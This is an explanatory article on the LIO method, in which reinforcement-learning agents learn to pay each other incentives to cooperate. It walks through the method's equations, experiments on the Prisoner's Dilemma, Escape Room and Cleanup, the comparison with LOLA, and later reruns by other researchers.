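# Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents (LIO): learned reward-giving for cooperation

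## Why do self-interested learning agents fail to cooperate, and why is the option to pay each other not enough?

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) is a method for training several computer programs, called agents, that share an environment but have separate goals. Each agent learns to give rewards to the others. The method belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error alongside each other. Jiachen Yang, Ang Li and colleagues from Georgia Tech, DeepMind and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, presented it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine-learning conference.

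LIO addresses an old problem. Learners that each pursue their own reward often end up with less than they could have had by cooperating. People regularly use payments to encourage cooperation, but giving learning agents the same option is not enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at discovering how paying others can be useful.

### Reinforcement learning with several learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A LIO agent's policy is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. Training runs in episodes, each of which is one play of the game from start to finish, and the environment resets after each one. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less.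 The LIO experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward arriving t steps into the episode is multiplied by 0.99^t.

Policy gradient methods are a common way to improve a policy. The agent plays an episode, choosing its actions partly at random. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed in that episode, then adjusts the network to make actions with high totals more probable and actions with low totals less probable. The adjustments are small, and training takes thousands of episodes. The totals leave out rewards from later episodes, which causes most of the problems described below.

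When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's return depends on what all of them do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) identify two difficulties that result. First, the environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view, because the other agents' policies are changing. Second, even if learning settles down, it may settle on a bad outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Most games of any complexity have many such equilibria, and some are terrible for everyone.

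### Two games that selfish learners get wrong

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Yang and colleagues use, one agent's reward is:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 | −3 |
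| **Agent defects** | 0 | −2 |

An agent gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same payoffs, splits this temptation into greed (getting 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator) and fear (getting −2 instead of −3 against a defector). Yet if both agents defect, each gets −2, which is worse than the −1 each would get if both cooperated.

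If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected reward in one round is 2q − p − 2. Cooperating lowers its own reward by 1, while its partner's cooperation raises it by 2. The agent controls only p, so policy gradient pushes p towards zero from every starting point, and the partner's learning does the same to q. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation in principle, because two agents that copy each other's last move (tit-for-tat) are in equilibrium and do well. But unconditional defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and independent learners tend to end up there.

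One could train all the agents to maximize the collective return, the sum of everyone's rewards from the environment. Yang and colleagues rule this out, arguing that it scales poorly to large populations and that self-interested parties may not agree to it. The second objection seems hard to overcome if different companies own the agents.

The paper introduces a second game, the Escape Room, as its main illustration. The game is written ER(N, M) and has N agents and three positions: a start, a lever and a door. The door opens only if M agents pull the lever, and M is smaller than N, so at least one agent is always free to leave. At each step, an agent either stays where it is, for a reward of 0, or moves. Moving to the lever gives a reward of -1, as does any other move when fewer than M agents are at the lever. When M agents are there, an agent at the door receives 10 and the episode ends.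 If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps.

In ER(2,1), the pair gets its highest collective return, 10 − 1 = 9, when one agent pulls the lever and the other walks out. In ER(3,2), two agents must pull, so the highest collective return is 10 − 2 = 8.

Independent learners miss these outcomes because an agent only ever loses reward by pulling the lever. If the partner goes to the lever with probability p in a single step of ER(2,1), going to the door has an expected reward of 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds 1/11. An untrained partner choosing at random among the three positions has p = 1/3, so early in training the door's expected reward is about +2.7, while the lever gives −1. Both agents therefore learn to head for the door, which lowers p. Once p drops below 1/11, the door's expected reward is negative too, and the best choice is to stay at the start.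 The policy-gradient agents that Yang and colleagues trained did end up either staying put or going to a door that nobody had opened.

The Escape Room is in one respect harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the Escape Room, the agent at the lever ends with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if everyone did nothing. Unless the agents swap roles between episodes, the environment's rewards give it no reason to help, so another agent has to pay it. Any payment above 1 and below 10 leaves both agents better off than if they had done nothing.

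### The delayed effect of a payment

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is to add a give-reward action to each agent's list of actions and have the agents learn when to use it through standard reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues explain why they expected this to work poorly. In their example, agent A1 sees which action agent A2 has chosen and can then send it a reward of 2. Since 2 is more than A2's penalty for pulling the lever, rewarding every pull should eventually teach A2 to pull it reliably and earn A1 its reward of 10.

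Standard learning, however, tends to train A1 out of paying, even where paying is profitable over the whole of training. If A2 tries the lever by chance in an early episode and A1 pays, the payment cannot have caused that pull, because A2 had already made its choice. The payment raises A2's reward for the pull from −1 to +1, and after the episode A2's policy update makes the lever slightly more probable. A2 needs many such updates before it pulls dependably, so the extra 10s that A1 collects as a result all come in later episodes. But A1's own update credits the give-reward action only with rewards from the episode in which A1 took it. In that episode the payment brought A1 nothing, or a loss of 2 if gifts are deducted from the giver's reward, because if A1 was at the door when A2 pulled the lever, it got its 10 whether it paid or not.

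*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) had already made the same point about a central planning agent that hands out rewards and punishments to the players. The planner's objective is the players' total return from the game, which depends directly on the players' policies but not on the planner's parameters. The gradient with respect to those parameters is therefore zero, so gradient ascent on this objective never changes the planner. The planner affects the total return only by altering the players' next updates, so a useful learning rule has to take those updates into account.

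Meulemans and colleagues reach much the same diagnosis in work that doesn't involve payments. They call an agent naive if it considers only the effects of its actions within the current episode, and learning-aware if it also considers the effects in later episodes, after the other agents have updated. These later effects are not only delayed but also very small when batches are large, because practical learners average over a batch of episodes before each update, and in a batch of size B a single action changes another agent's update by order 1/B.

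This argument assumes that recipients change their behaviour only between episodes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can also adapt to an opponent during a game. These agents use sequence models, networks that condition each action on the whole history of the episode. Each agent played half its episodes of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which it was facing. Under these conditions, standard reinforcement learning led to cooperation. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, training ended in mutual defection. If an opponent adapts within the episode, the effect of influencing it shows up in the return that standard learning already measures. The small networks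 in the LIO experiments have little such ability, so the delay still applies to them. It may matter much less for agents built on large sequence models, although Weis and colleagues did not test payments.

### Earlier attempts to change the rewards

Economists studied payments between players, which they call side payments, long before anyone trained agents to make them. Their results give a second reason for caution, unrelated to slow learning. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies games in which players can first make binding public offers such as "if you do this, I will pay you that". In one example, two players can each contribute to a public good. Both get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets −1 and the free-rider gets 4. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium of the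 altered game. But these promises are unstable, because either player can do better by instead offering to pay the other slightly more than 1 for each contribution that either of them makes. The other player then contributes alone, and the one who switched free-rides and keeps almost 3. Even fully rational players with complete information and enforceable contracts can therefore fail to reach the efficient outcome, because each designs its offers for its own benefit.

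Other researchers changed how an agent's own reward is calculated. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward when it was doing better than the others, a crude model of guilt, and another when it was doing worse, a model of envy. They studied dilemmas in which selfish acts benefit an agent now but hurt the group later, as when a fishing fleet empties a lake. The guilt penalty arrives at the moment of the selfish act, so the agent does not have to trace a much later collapse back to its cause. However, the designer has to set the strength of both penalties by hand and be able to build them into every agent that needs them.

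Lupu and Precup tested the give-reward action in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ten agents gathered apples that regrew more slowly as an area emptied and never returned once it was bare. The agents could also fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps, and a second beam that gave a reward of 1, split among the agents it reached. They compared three rules for gifts. Under the first, the giver loses the reward it gives. Under the other two, it draws on a separate budget, which is either fixed or grows as the giver gathers apples. The group avoided a long collapse in its harvest only under the first rule.

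This apparent success for gifting was partly an accident of the experiment's design. The two beams had the same range, and random exploration forced agents to make costly gifts to whoever stood in front of them. They therefore learned early to shoot their neighbours out of the way, which later kept the number of harvesters down to what the orchard could support. Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts had encouraged some restraint. Under all three rules, though, agents eventually made almost no deliberate gifts. Lupu and Precup attribute this to free-riding, because each agent does best by receiving others' gifts and keeping its own rewards. The delayed-effect argument predicts the same decline, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

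The closest earlier method is the planner of Baumann and colleagues. It avoids the zero gradient by estimating how each player's policy will change at the next learning step and choosing rewards that improve the total return after that change. This look-ahead comes from LOLA, an earlier algorithm in which agents try to steer each other's learning through their ordinary actions. In two-player matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner steered players to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. But the planner is a benevolent outsider with authority to reward and punish everyone, and a population of agents with different owners may have no such outsider.

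LIO removes the planner and has the agents reward each other instead. Each agent has a policy, which it trains on all the reward it receives, and a separate network called an incentive function, which takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them. The agent trains the incentive function selfishly, to maximize the extrinsic reward (the reward from the environment) that it collects after the recipients have learned from its incentives, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

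## How does an LIO agent learn which rewards to give?

An incentive does nothing for the agent that gives it until the recipient has learned from it. LIO therefore uses two episodes for every change to the incentive functions, one before the recipients learn and one after. A round of training goes as follows:

1. All the agents play an episode. At each step every agent picks an action and sees what the others picked, and its incentive function then sets a reward for each of them.
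2. Each agent updates its policy by policy gradient, counting both its extrinsic reward and the incentives it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise the extrinsic return it collected in the second episode, less a charge for the incentives it gave in the first.

Suppose that in ER(2,1), the two-player Escape Room, A2 pulls the lever in the first episode and A1 gives it a reward of 1.5. A2's update makes it slightly more likely to pull the lever again, so A1 is slightly more likely to get its own reward of 10 in the second episode. Step 4 attributes that improvement to the reward A1 gave, which standard reinforcement learning could not do.

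Online cross-validation means adjusting something on one sample of experience and testing it on the next. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already used it to tune a learning algorithm's settings while the agent trained. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by LIO's first author, uses it for a central planner that sets everyone's incentives. According to the paper, it would be ideal to hold the incentives fixed until the agents had finished learning and then measure the result, but every adjustment would require a full training run, so the test comes after only a little learning. The follow-up also needs fewer episodes because it uses each second episode as the first episode of the next round.

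### The equations

Write eⱼ(t) for the extrinsic reward that agent j gets at step t, and gᵢⱼ(t) for the incentive that agent i gives it. Agent j's total reward is

rⱼ(t) = eⱼ(t) + Σᵢ gᵢⱼ(t),

where the sum runs over all the other agents. Agent j's policy has parameters θⱼ, and agent i's incentive function has parameters ηᵢ. After the first episode, j's policy parameters become

θⱼ′ = θⱼ + β Σₜ Gⱼ(t) ∇log πⱼ(t).

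πⱼ(t) is the probability j's policy gave the action j took at step t, and ∇log πⱼ(t) is the direction to move θⱼ to make that action more probable. Gⱼ(t) is j's discounted total reward from step t onwards, and β is the learning rate. This is an ordinary policy gradient update. Because Gⱼ(t) includes the incentives, the updated policy parameters θⱼ′ depend on the giver's parameters ηᵢ.

The giver adjusts ηᵢ to maximize

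Jᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ eᵢ′(t)] − α Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(t).

The expectation is i's extrinsic return in the second episode (marked by the prime), with discount factor γ. The subtracted term is the sum of the incentives i gave in the first episode, multiplied by a weight α. Jᵢ leaves out the incentives i receives because i's policy update has already counted them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also leaves out received rewards, in a different incentive method, but gives another reason. Agents that counted received rewards when deciding what to give could learn to pass rewards back and forth regardless of what was happening in the game.

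To improve Jᵢ, the algorithm needs to know how i's extrinsic return, Eᵢ for short, changes with ηᵢ. The incentives affect that return only through the recipients' updated policies, so the chain rule gives

∂Eᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ′/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ (∂Eᵢ/∂θⱼ′).

The derivative ∂θⱼ′/∂ηᵢ measures how a small change in i's incentive function would have altered j's update, and ∂Eᵢ/∂θⱼ′ measures how much i gains or loses from a small change in j's policy. Their product measures how much i would have gained or lost by changing its incentive function and thereby altering j's update. There is one product per recipient, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of agents.

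Differentiating j's update gives

∂θⱼ′/∂ηᵢ = β Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(t) (∂Gⱼ(t)/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ.

A computer can calculate this exactly, because the incentives are the output of a known network and are simply added to j's return. The sum covers only the actions that j took, so the giver learns nothing about rewarding an action that j never tries. Yang and colleagues therefore made all agents choose actions at random some of the time. In ER(2,1), the share of random choices started at one half and fell to a tenth.

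The algorithm estimates ∂Eᵢ/∂θⱼ′ from the second episode. The calculation resembles an ordinary policy gradient for *j*, except that it weights the directions that make *j*'s actions more probable by the extrinsic reward *i* collected afterwards, not *j*'s own reward. If A2 pulls the lever and A1 then gets 10, the estimate favours more pulling. Rewarding A2 for pulling also makes it more likely to pull, so A1 increases the reward it gives for pulling the lever.

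### Limits on the incentives, and who pays

The incentive function outputs one reward per agent, bounded between 0 and a fixed maximum. The reward an agent would give itself is set to zero. The maximum was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the Escape Room, enough to outweigh anything a recipient could lose by cooperating.

This version of LIO can therefore reward but never punish. Dong and colleagues allow both, and the giver loses some of its own reward in proportion to the size of the incentive. An agent that relies on rewards has to keep giving them for as long as its partner would stop cooperating without them, whereas an agent that penalizes defection loses nothing once nobody defects.

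Recipients cannot refuse an incentive, because the algorithm adds it to their reward automatically. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and refuse others. The giver sets each incentive after seeing the recipient's action and may set it differently in the next round, so an incentive is not a binding contract.

Yang and colleagues penalize the incentive function, not the policy, for the rewards an agent gives, because they argue that only the part of the agent that chooses those rewards should be penalized for them. If A1's policy were penalized for the 1.5 that A1 gave away while standing at the door, policy gradient would make A1 less likely to go to the door, although going there did not cause A1 to give the reward.

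Training is sensitive to the weight α. If it is too high, the penalty on giving rewards pushes all incentives to zero at the start of training, before either side has learned what they can achieve. If it is zero, nothing discourages an agent from giving useless rewards. Yang and colleagues report that 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ worked well. They set α to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Escape Room, they set it to 1 but applied the penalty through a separate optimizer, at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the objective.

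With α at 10⁻⁴, giving a reward of 2 lowers the giver's objective by only 0.0002, and this penalty isn't used to train the giver's policy. The recipient learns from the full 2. During training, LIO's incentives therefore mostly add reward rather than transfer it from one agent to another. That makes the problem easier than the one Lupu and Precup posed, in which gifts reduced the giver's own reward.

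### Doing without access to other agents' parameters

The method described so far requires the giver to know each recipient's policy parameters, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out. Separately owned agents would be unlikely to share these parameters, so Yang and colleagues built a decentralized variant, LIO-dec, in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour.

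After each episode, agent i estimates j's policy parameters by finding the ones that make j's observed actions most probable, given what j could see at the time. It then calculates the update j would have made to its policy if this estimate were right, and differentiates through that update instead of the real one.

Agent i must still observe or estimate what j saw, what j did and what extrinsic reward j received. It must also know that j learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that these conditions hold wherever incentives are feasible, because an agent needs the same information to give incentives rationally. That seems true of j's actions but not necessarily of the rest. An employer can see that a job is done and pay for it without knowing how unpleasant the worker found it. Agents with different owners may also have reason to conceal their rewards, since an agent that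 appears harder to persuade might get a larger incentive.

Estimating the other agent's parameters also worsens results. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used the same maximum-likelihood method with LOLA, whose agents influence each other through ordinary actions instead of by giving rewards. They tested it on a game in which two agents pick up coloured coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent. LOLA agents took their own colour around 80% of the time with access to each other's true parameters, but around 60% with estimated ones. Many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour in a neural network, so an observer cannot recover the true ones, and the errors make the gradients noisier and biased.

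### A proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the proof, an agent's policy is just its probability of cooperating. Its incentive function is two numbers, x and y, which are the rewards it gives its partner for cooperating and for defecting.

Since cooperating always costs an agent 1 in extrinsic reward, with incentives it changes the agent's total reward by x − y − 1. Policy gradient therefore changes the recipient's probability of cooperating by

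k(x − y − 1),

where k is the policy's learning rate divided by 1 − γ. Cooperation becomes more likely once the partner pays at least 1 more for it than for defection.

The giver is always better off by 2 when its partner cooperates. Raising x or lowering y by a small amount d raises the partner's next probability of cooperating by kd. The giver's gradient therefore always pushes x up and y down, and its size does not depend on either agent's current behaviour. The gap between x and y widens past 1, after which both agents learn to cooperate.

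The following numbers are illustrative, not experimental. Each agent starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and gives the other a reward of 1 for either action. k is 0.1, and each update of the incentive function adds 0.2 to x and subtracts 0.2 from y.

| Round | Reward for cooperating (x) | Reward for defecting (y) | Change in probability of cooperating | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
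| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | +0.02 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | +0.06 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +0.10 | 0.50 |

The probability of cooperation falls for three rounds, because the incentives don't yet favour it by enough, and then takes another three to return to its starting value. If y then stays at zero while x keeps rising, the probability reaches 1 in round 10. Each agent's expected extrinsic reward drops from −1.5 to −1.68 before rising to −1.

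This works only if both agents give rewards. If one gives none, its partner's probability of cooperating falls by k every round. The LIO agent in such a pair learns to defect, while still rewarding the other for cooperating.

The proof also assumes that agents have exact gradients, which real agents have to estimate from a few noisy episodes, that players have no memory of earlier rounds, and that giving rewards doesn't reduce the giver's own reward. The last assumption is substantial. Suppose the giver in the example instead loses as much reward as it gives (α = 1). If the partner cooperates with probability p, giving an extra d for cooperation reduces the giver's reward by pd on average. It also raises the partner's next probability of cooperating by 0.1d, which is worth 0.2d to the giver. Once p is above 0.2, the giver does better by giving less, so the agents never settle into full cooperation.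 With α at 0.001, the giver's loss is far too small to have this effect.

Counting the rewards an agent gives in full makes the calculation go wrong, because Jᵢ weighs all of them against the benefit from a single later episode, although the change in the partner's behaviour may last much longer. A small α partly corrects for this by understating the rewards given, about as crudely as the objective understates the benefit. Yang and colleagues mention differentiating through a sequence of recipient updates as a more principled remedy. They have no convergence proof for games with several steps, where each agent's policy and incentive function learn from different episodes but affect each other through the other agents' learning.

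### How LIO differs from LOLA

LOLA also works by differentiating through another agent's update. Agent 1 maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which is its return after agent 2 has taken one ordinary learning step, Δθ₂ = λ ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where λ is agent 2's learning rate. For small steps, this adds a shaping term to agent 1's usual gradient:

λ (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The term multiplies the effect of agent 2's policy on agent 1's return by the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's learning step. LIO's chain rule has the same form, but it uses a separate set of incentive parameters in place of agent 1's policy parameters θ₁.

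That exception applies in the memoryless Prisoner's Dilemma, where agent 2 loses the same 1 by cooperating whatever agent 1 does. The mixed derivative in the shaping term is therefore zero, and LOLA reduces to selfish learning. Agent 1's cooperation benefits agent 2 equally whether or not agent 2 cooperates, so it gives agent 2 no reason to cooperate. For LOLA to work, agents must remember the previous round and respond to it. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents with this memory mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, against −1.98 for independent learners. LIO doesn't need the memory, because an incentive already depends on what the recipient has just done. Unlike LOLA, though, it needs an environment in which agents can reward each other.

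The two methods also differ in timing. LOLA optimizes against the other agent's next learning step and assumes that this step will respond to agent 1's new parameters. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, object that the opponent cannot see those parameters until the step after. LIO instead measures what happens after the recipient's real update. Yang and colleagues say this reduces variance, and a version of LIO that used a single episode for both the update and the measurement did worse. LIO still has to extrapolate, because its gradient describes how different incentives would have changed the recipient's latest update. This helps only if the next update responds to incentives in a similar way.

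Yang and colleagues also note that the original LOLA rule omits a generally nonzero term that arises because ∂V₁/∂θ₂ depends on θ₁. In LIO the corresponding term is exactly zero, because a giver's incentive parameters have no direct effect on its own extrinsic return.

LOLA's prediction is also wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, since each assumes the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent for this reason. Letcher and colleagues illustrate the harm with a game about a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. Both riders do best by coordinating, but each slightly prefers to pedal in its own direction. Two LOLA riders both push hard, each expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off than at the game's ordinary equilibria. LIO is less prone to this error because recipients' policies do learn in the way givers assume. But each giver still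 treats the other agents' incentive functions as fixed, even though they change every round.

Anticipating more learning steps does not necessarily help. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they anticipated a few of each other's learning steps. When they anticipated many, each tried to extort cooperation from the other on unfair terms, and both earned less. Yang and colleagues propose extending LIO through a longer sequence of recipient updates, which could carry a similar risk.

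## What did the experiments show, and have later tests confirmed it?

Yang and colleagues tested LIO on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Escape Room and Cleanup. They repeated training 20 times in the first two games and five times in Cleanup. LIO agents came close to the best possible collective return in all three. Other researchers have since reproduced the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, less clearly, in two-agent Cleanup. With more agents, or in other games, LIO has usually done worse than the methods these researchers compared it with.

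### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Escape Room

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each episode lasted five rounds, and each agent could see both agents' moves from the previous round. Two LIO agents ended with a combined extrinsic reward of about −2 per round, which is the total for mutual cooperation. The proof had assumed exact gradients, and this experiment showed that LIO can also work with noisy ones. But LOLA had already done about as well in this game.

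When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating, as the equations predict. The pair's combined extrinsic reward settled near −3, and the partner bore the entire loss. Counting only the game's own payoffs, the partner did worse than it would have under mutual defection. The LIO agent gave up none of its own reward to provide the incentives.

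In the Escape Room, groups of LIO agents came close to the maximum group reward, which is 9 in ER(2,1) and 8 in ER(3,2). LIO-dec, a variant that estimates other agents' policies from their behaviour, also solved both versions but learned more slowly. Yang and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners that had an action for giving rewards, either of a fixed amount or of any amount up to 2. Some of those runs solved the game and others failed. LOLA agents with give-reward actions were similarly inconsistent.

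Yang and colleagues call this strong evidence that conventional reinforcement learning is badly suited to learning incentives. But the comparison is not quite even, because the ordinary learners lost as much reward as they gave, whereas a LIO agent's policy is trained without that deduction. Removing the deduction for the ordinary learners would have made a cleaner control. They would probably still have struggled, because the benefit of giving would have been just as delayed.

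An asymmetric version of the game separates the two roles. Agent A1 can only use the door, and loses reward at every step while the door stays shut. Agent A2 can only pull the lever, which reduces its reward by 1, and it never gets any positive reward from the game. Only A1 can give rewards, and A2 is an ordinary learner. With LIO as A1, the pair quickly reached a combined return of about 9. With LOLA as A1, the pair found the solution in two of 20 runs.

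Yang and colleagues also tested a giver in this game that kept its behaviour fixed over many of A2's episodes, then learned from the average extrinsic reward it earned in test episodes at the end. It improved, but much more gradually than LIO. This supports the diagnosis that delay is the main obstacle, since ordinary reinforcement learning could learn to give rewards once each learning step covered enough of the recipient's training. However, the recipient in that test was a simpler and faster learner, so the speeds are not strictly comparable.

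The single-episode version of LIO earned A1 less, varied more between runs and gave A2 more than it needed.

Even under full LIO, A2 ended up with a small net loss because the incentives it received were less than the penalty for pulling the lever. According to Yang and colleagues, A1 has to give more than 1 only until A2 has learned to pull the lever regularly. After that, A2 explores so little that it may never discover that staying put would be better. Similarly, in ER(3,2), the agents pulling the lever late in training received between 0.5 and 1 for a move that carried a penalty of 1. Cooperation in these runs therefore depended partly on recipients no longer exploring. A recipient that kept trying alternatives would presumably have needed a larger incentive.

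### Cleanup

Cleanup is closer to the problems that interest researchers in this field. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from an orchard, while waste builds up in a nearby river. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and they stop growing once it passes a threshold. An agent can clear waste by firing a cleaning beam, but it earns nothing for this, and any agent can take the apples that follow. Each episode begins with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so an agent has to clear some waste first.

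The original game has five agents and a large map. Yang and colleagues used two agents, maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares, and episodes of 50 steps. They removed a second beam that temporarily knocks rivals out of the game, and they stopped agents from turning, so agents have to walk to the river to clean it. They argue that this last change makes the dilemma harder, because an agent can no longer clean from among the apples. That seems right, but the other changes make the game easier, since each agent can see the whole map and has only one other agent to reward. The incentive function also received a signal for whether the other agent had fired its cleaning beam, instead of that agent's exact action, so the designers had already picked out the behaviour worth rewarding.

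On both maps of this small version of Cleanup, LIO agents collected more apples than either inequity-averse agents, which have the artificial guilt described earlier, or ordinary actor-critic agents, which combine policy gradient with a learned estimate of future reward. LIO agents also came close to agents trained centrally to maximize the joint reward. One LIO agent stayed by the river and cleaned, while the other took almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary agents, though selfish, also learned to clean the river, but they then competed for the apples instead of specializing.

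Even LIO's advantage over ordinary agents in Cleanup is in dispute. *D3C* (2020) proposes a rival method of the same name, in which agents learn how much weight to put on one another's rewards. It reports that ordinary actor-critic agents trained on LIO's version of Cleanup reached the maximum collective return, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues had found. Since D3C and LIO both came close to that maximum, the paper concludes that the game could not show whether D3C or LIO was better. But *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), which reuses the 7×7 map, describes the dilemma as apparently unsolvable without some added incentive. The results may conflict because the researchers trained their ordinary agents differently, in which case part of LIO's lead in Cleanup came from a weak baseline.

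Yang and colleagues also tested what the incentive function had learned in Cleanup. At intervals during training, they paired the apple-collecting agent with three scripted partners. One moved around in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the collector rewarded the successful cleaner significantly more than the one that missed, so it had learned to reward the result and not just the use of the beam.

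After 40,000 episodes, the agent was rewarding misses as well. When a NeurIPS reviewer asked why, Yang and colleagues suggested that it may have "forgotten" the difference. By then its real partner cleaned reliably and hardly ever missed, so the agent no longer saw examples of a miss in training. They suggested making agents explore more, and pointed out that incentives stayed accurate in the Escape Room, where at least 10% of choices remained random, compared with 5% in Cleanup. But the two games are very different, and a Cleanup run with more exploration would have been a better test. The forgetting did no harm while the partner stayed the same, but an agent that met a new partner at that point could have rewarded it for misses.

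### The reviewers' objections

All three reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper were favourable but found gaps in the experiments. One noted that no experiment had more than three agents and asked for five or more, preferably in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues added a five-agent Escape Room, ER(5,3), in which LIO reached the maximum total reward of 17, with two agents leaving for 10 each and three pulling the lever for −1 each. They also replied that the computation would stay manageable with more agents. Their response addresses the concern about computation better than the concern about learning. In the Escape Room, an agent needs to make only one correct move, and everyone can see who made it. In a large game of Cleanup, it is much harder to tell whose work produced an apple.

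The same reviewer wanted a comparison with Social Influence, a method that rewards agents for affecting what others do. The authors replied that its code was not public, so they compared the methods indirectly. In the original five-agent Cleanup, inequity-averse agents had scored about 250 after 160 million steps, while Social Influence agents had scored 200 after 300 million. The authors argued that LIO should compare favourably with Social Influence because it beat inequity aversion in the small version. This is weak evidence, because LIO's advantage with two agents on a small map might not hold with five on a large one. The reviewer nevertheless raised the paper's score, citing "additional experiments with the Social Influence paper", although the authors had not run Social Influence.

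Another reviewer asked for a systematic test of the cost weight α, suspecting that agents settle into distinct roles because giving rewards is costly. With a lower cost, the reviewer expected the roles to blur and the collective return to fall. The authors agreed that the test would be informative, but the published paper reports only which values worked. Its Cleanup result counts somewhat against the reviewer's theory, because the agents there divided the work clearly with α at 10⁻⁴, where giving rewards has almost no cost.

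### Reruns by other researchers

Researchers retrained LIO as a baseline in three later papers. Each paper proposed a rival method, so the researchers had more reason to get good results from their own method than from LIO.

*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the rerun closest to the original. The team used LIO's published code and included Hongyuan Zha, who co-wrote the LIO paper. Their method, RESVO, has agents share portions of their rewards and learn distinct roles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO and RESVO produced the best cooperation of the five methods tested, although LIO's cooperation continued to fluctuate. In ER(3,2), LIO found the solution but needed about four times as much training as RESVO, and its agents kept trading places between the lever and the door.

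LIO's division of labour also reappeared in two-agent Cleanup on the 10×10 map, but it was less clear-cut than in the 2020 experiments. The cleaner did not always clean, and it kept giving rewards to the apple collector, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that only the collector gave rewards late in training. Li and colleagues attribute the unstable roles to this constant exchange of rewards. Fixed roles also have a drawback, because an agent that always pulls the lever always takes the penalty, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such roles may be unfair.

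The same experiment shows that a method's results can depend heavily on who runs it. *D3C* reports near-optimal returns for its own method on LIO's version of Cleanup, but when Li and colleagues ran D3C on the 10×10 map, its agents hardly cleaned at all, and few apples grew.

Li and colleagues then used a Cleanup map of 48×18 squares with ten agents and episodes of 400 steps. Over ten runs, RESVO earned roughly twice as much as LIO. LIO still divided the work better than D3C and one other reward-sharing method, whose agents mostly went after apples. RESVO had help that LIO did not, because its designers set the number of roles to two, the right number for Cleanup. Its performance fell sharply when they chose a number far too high or too low.

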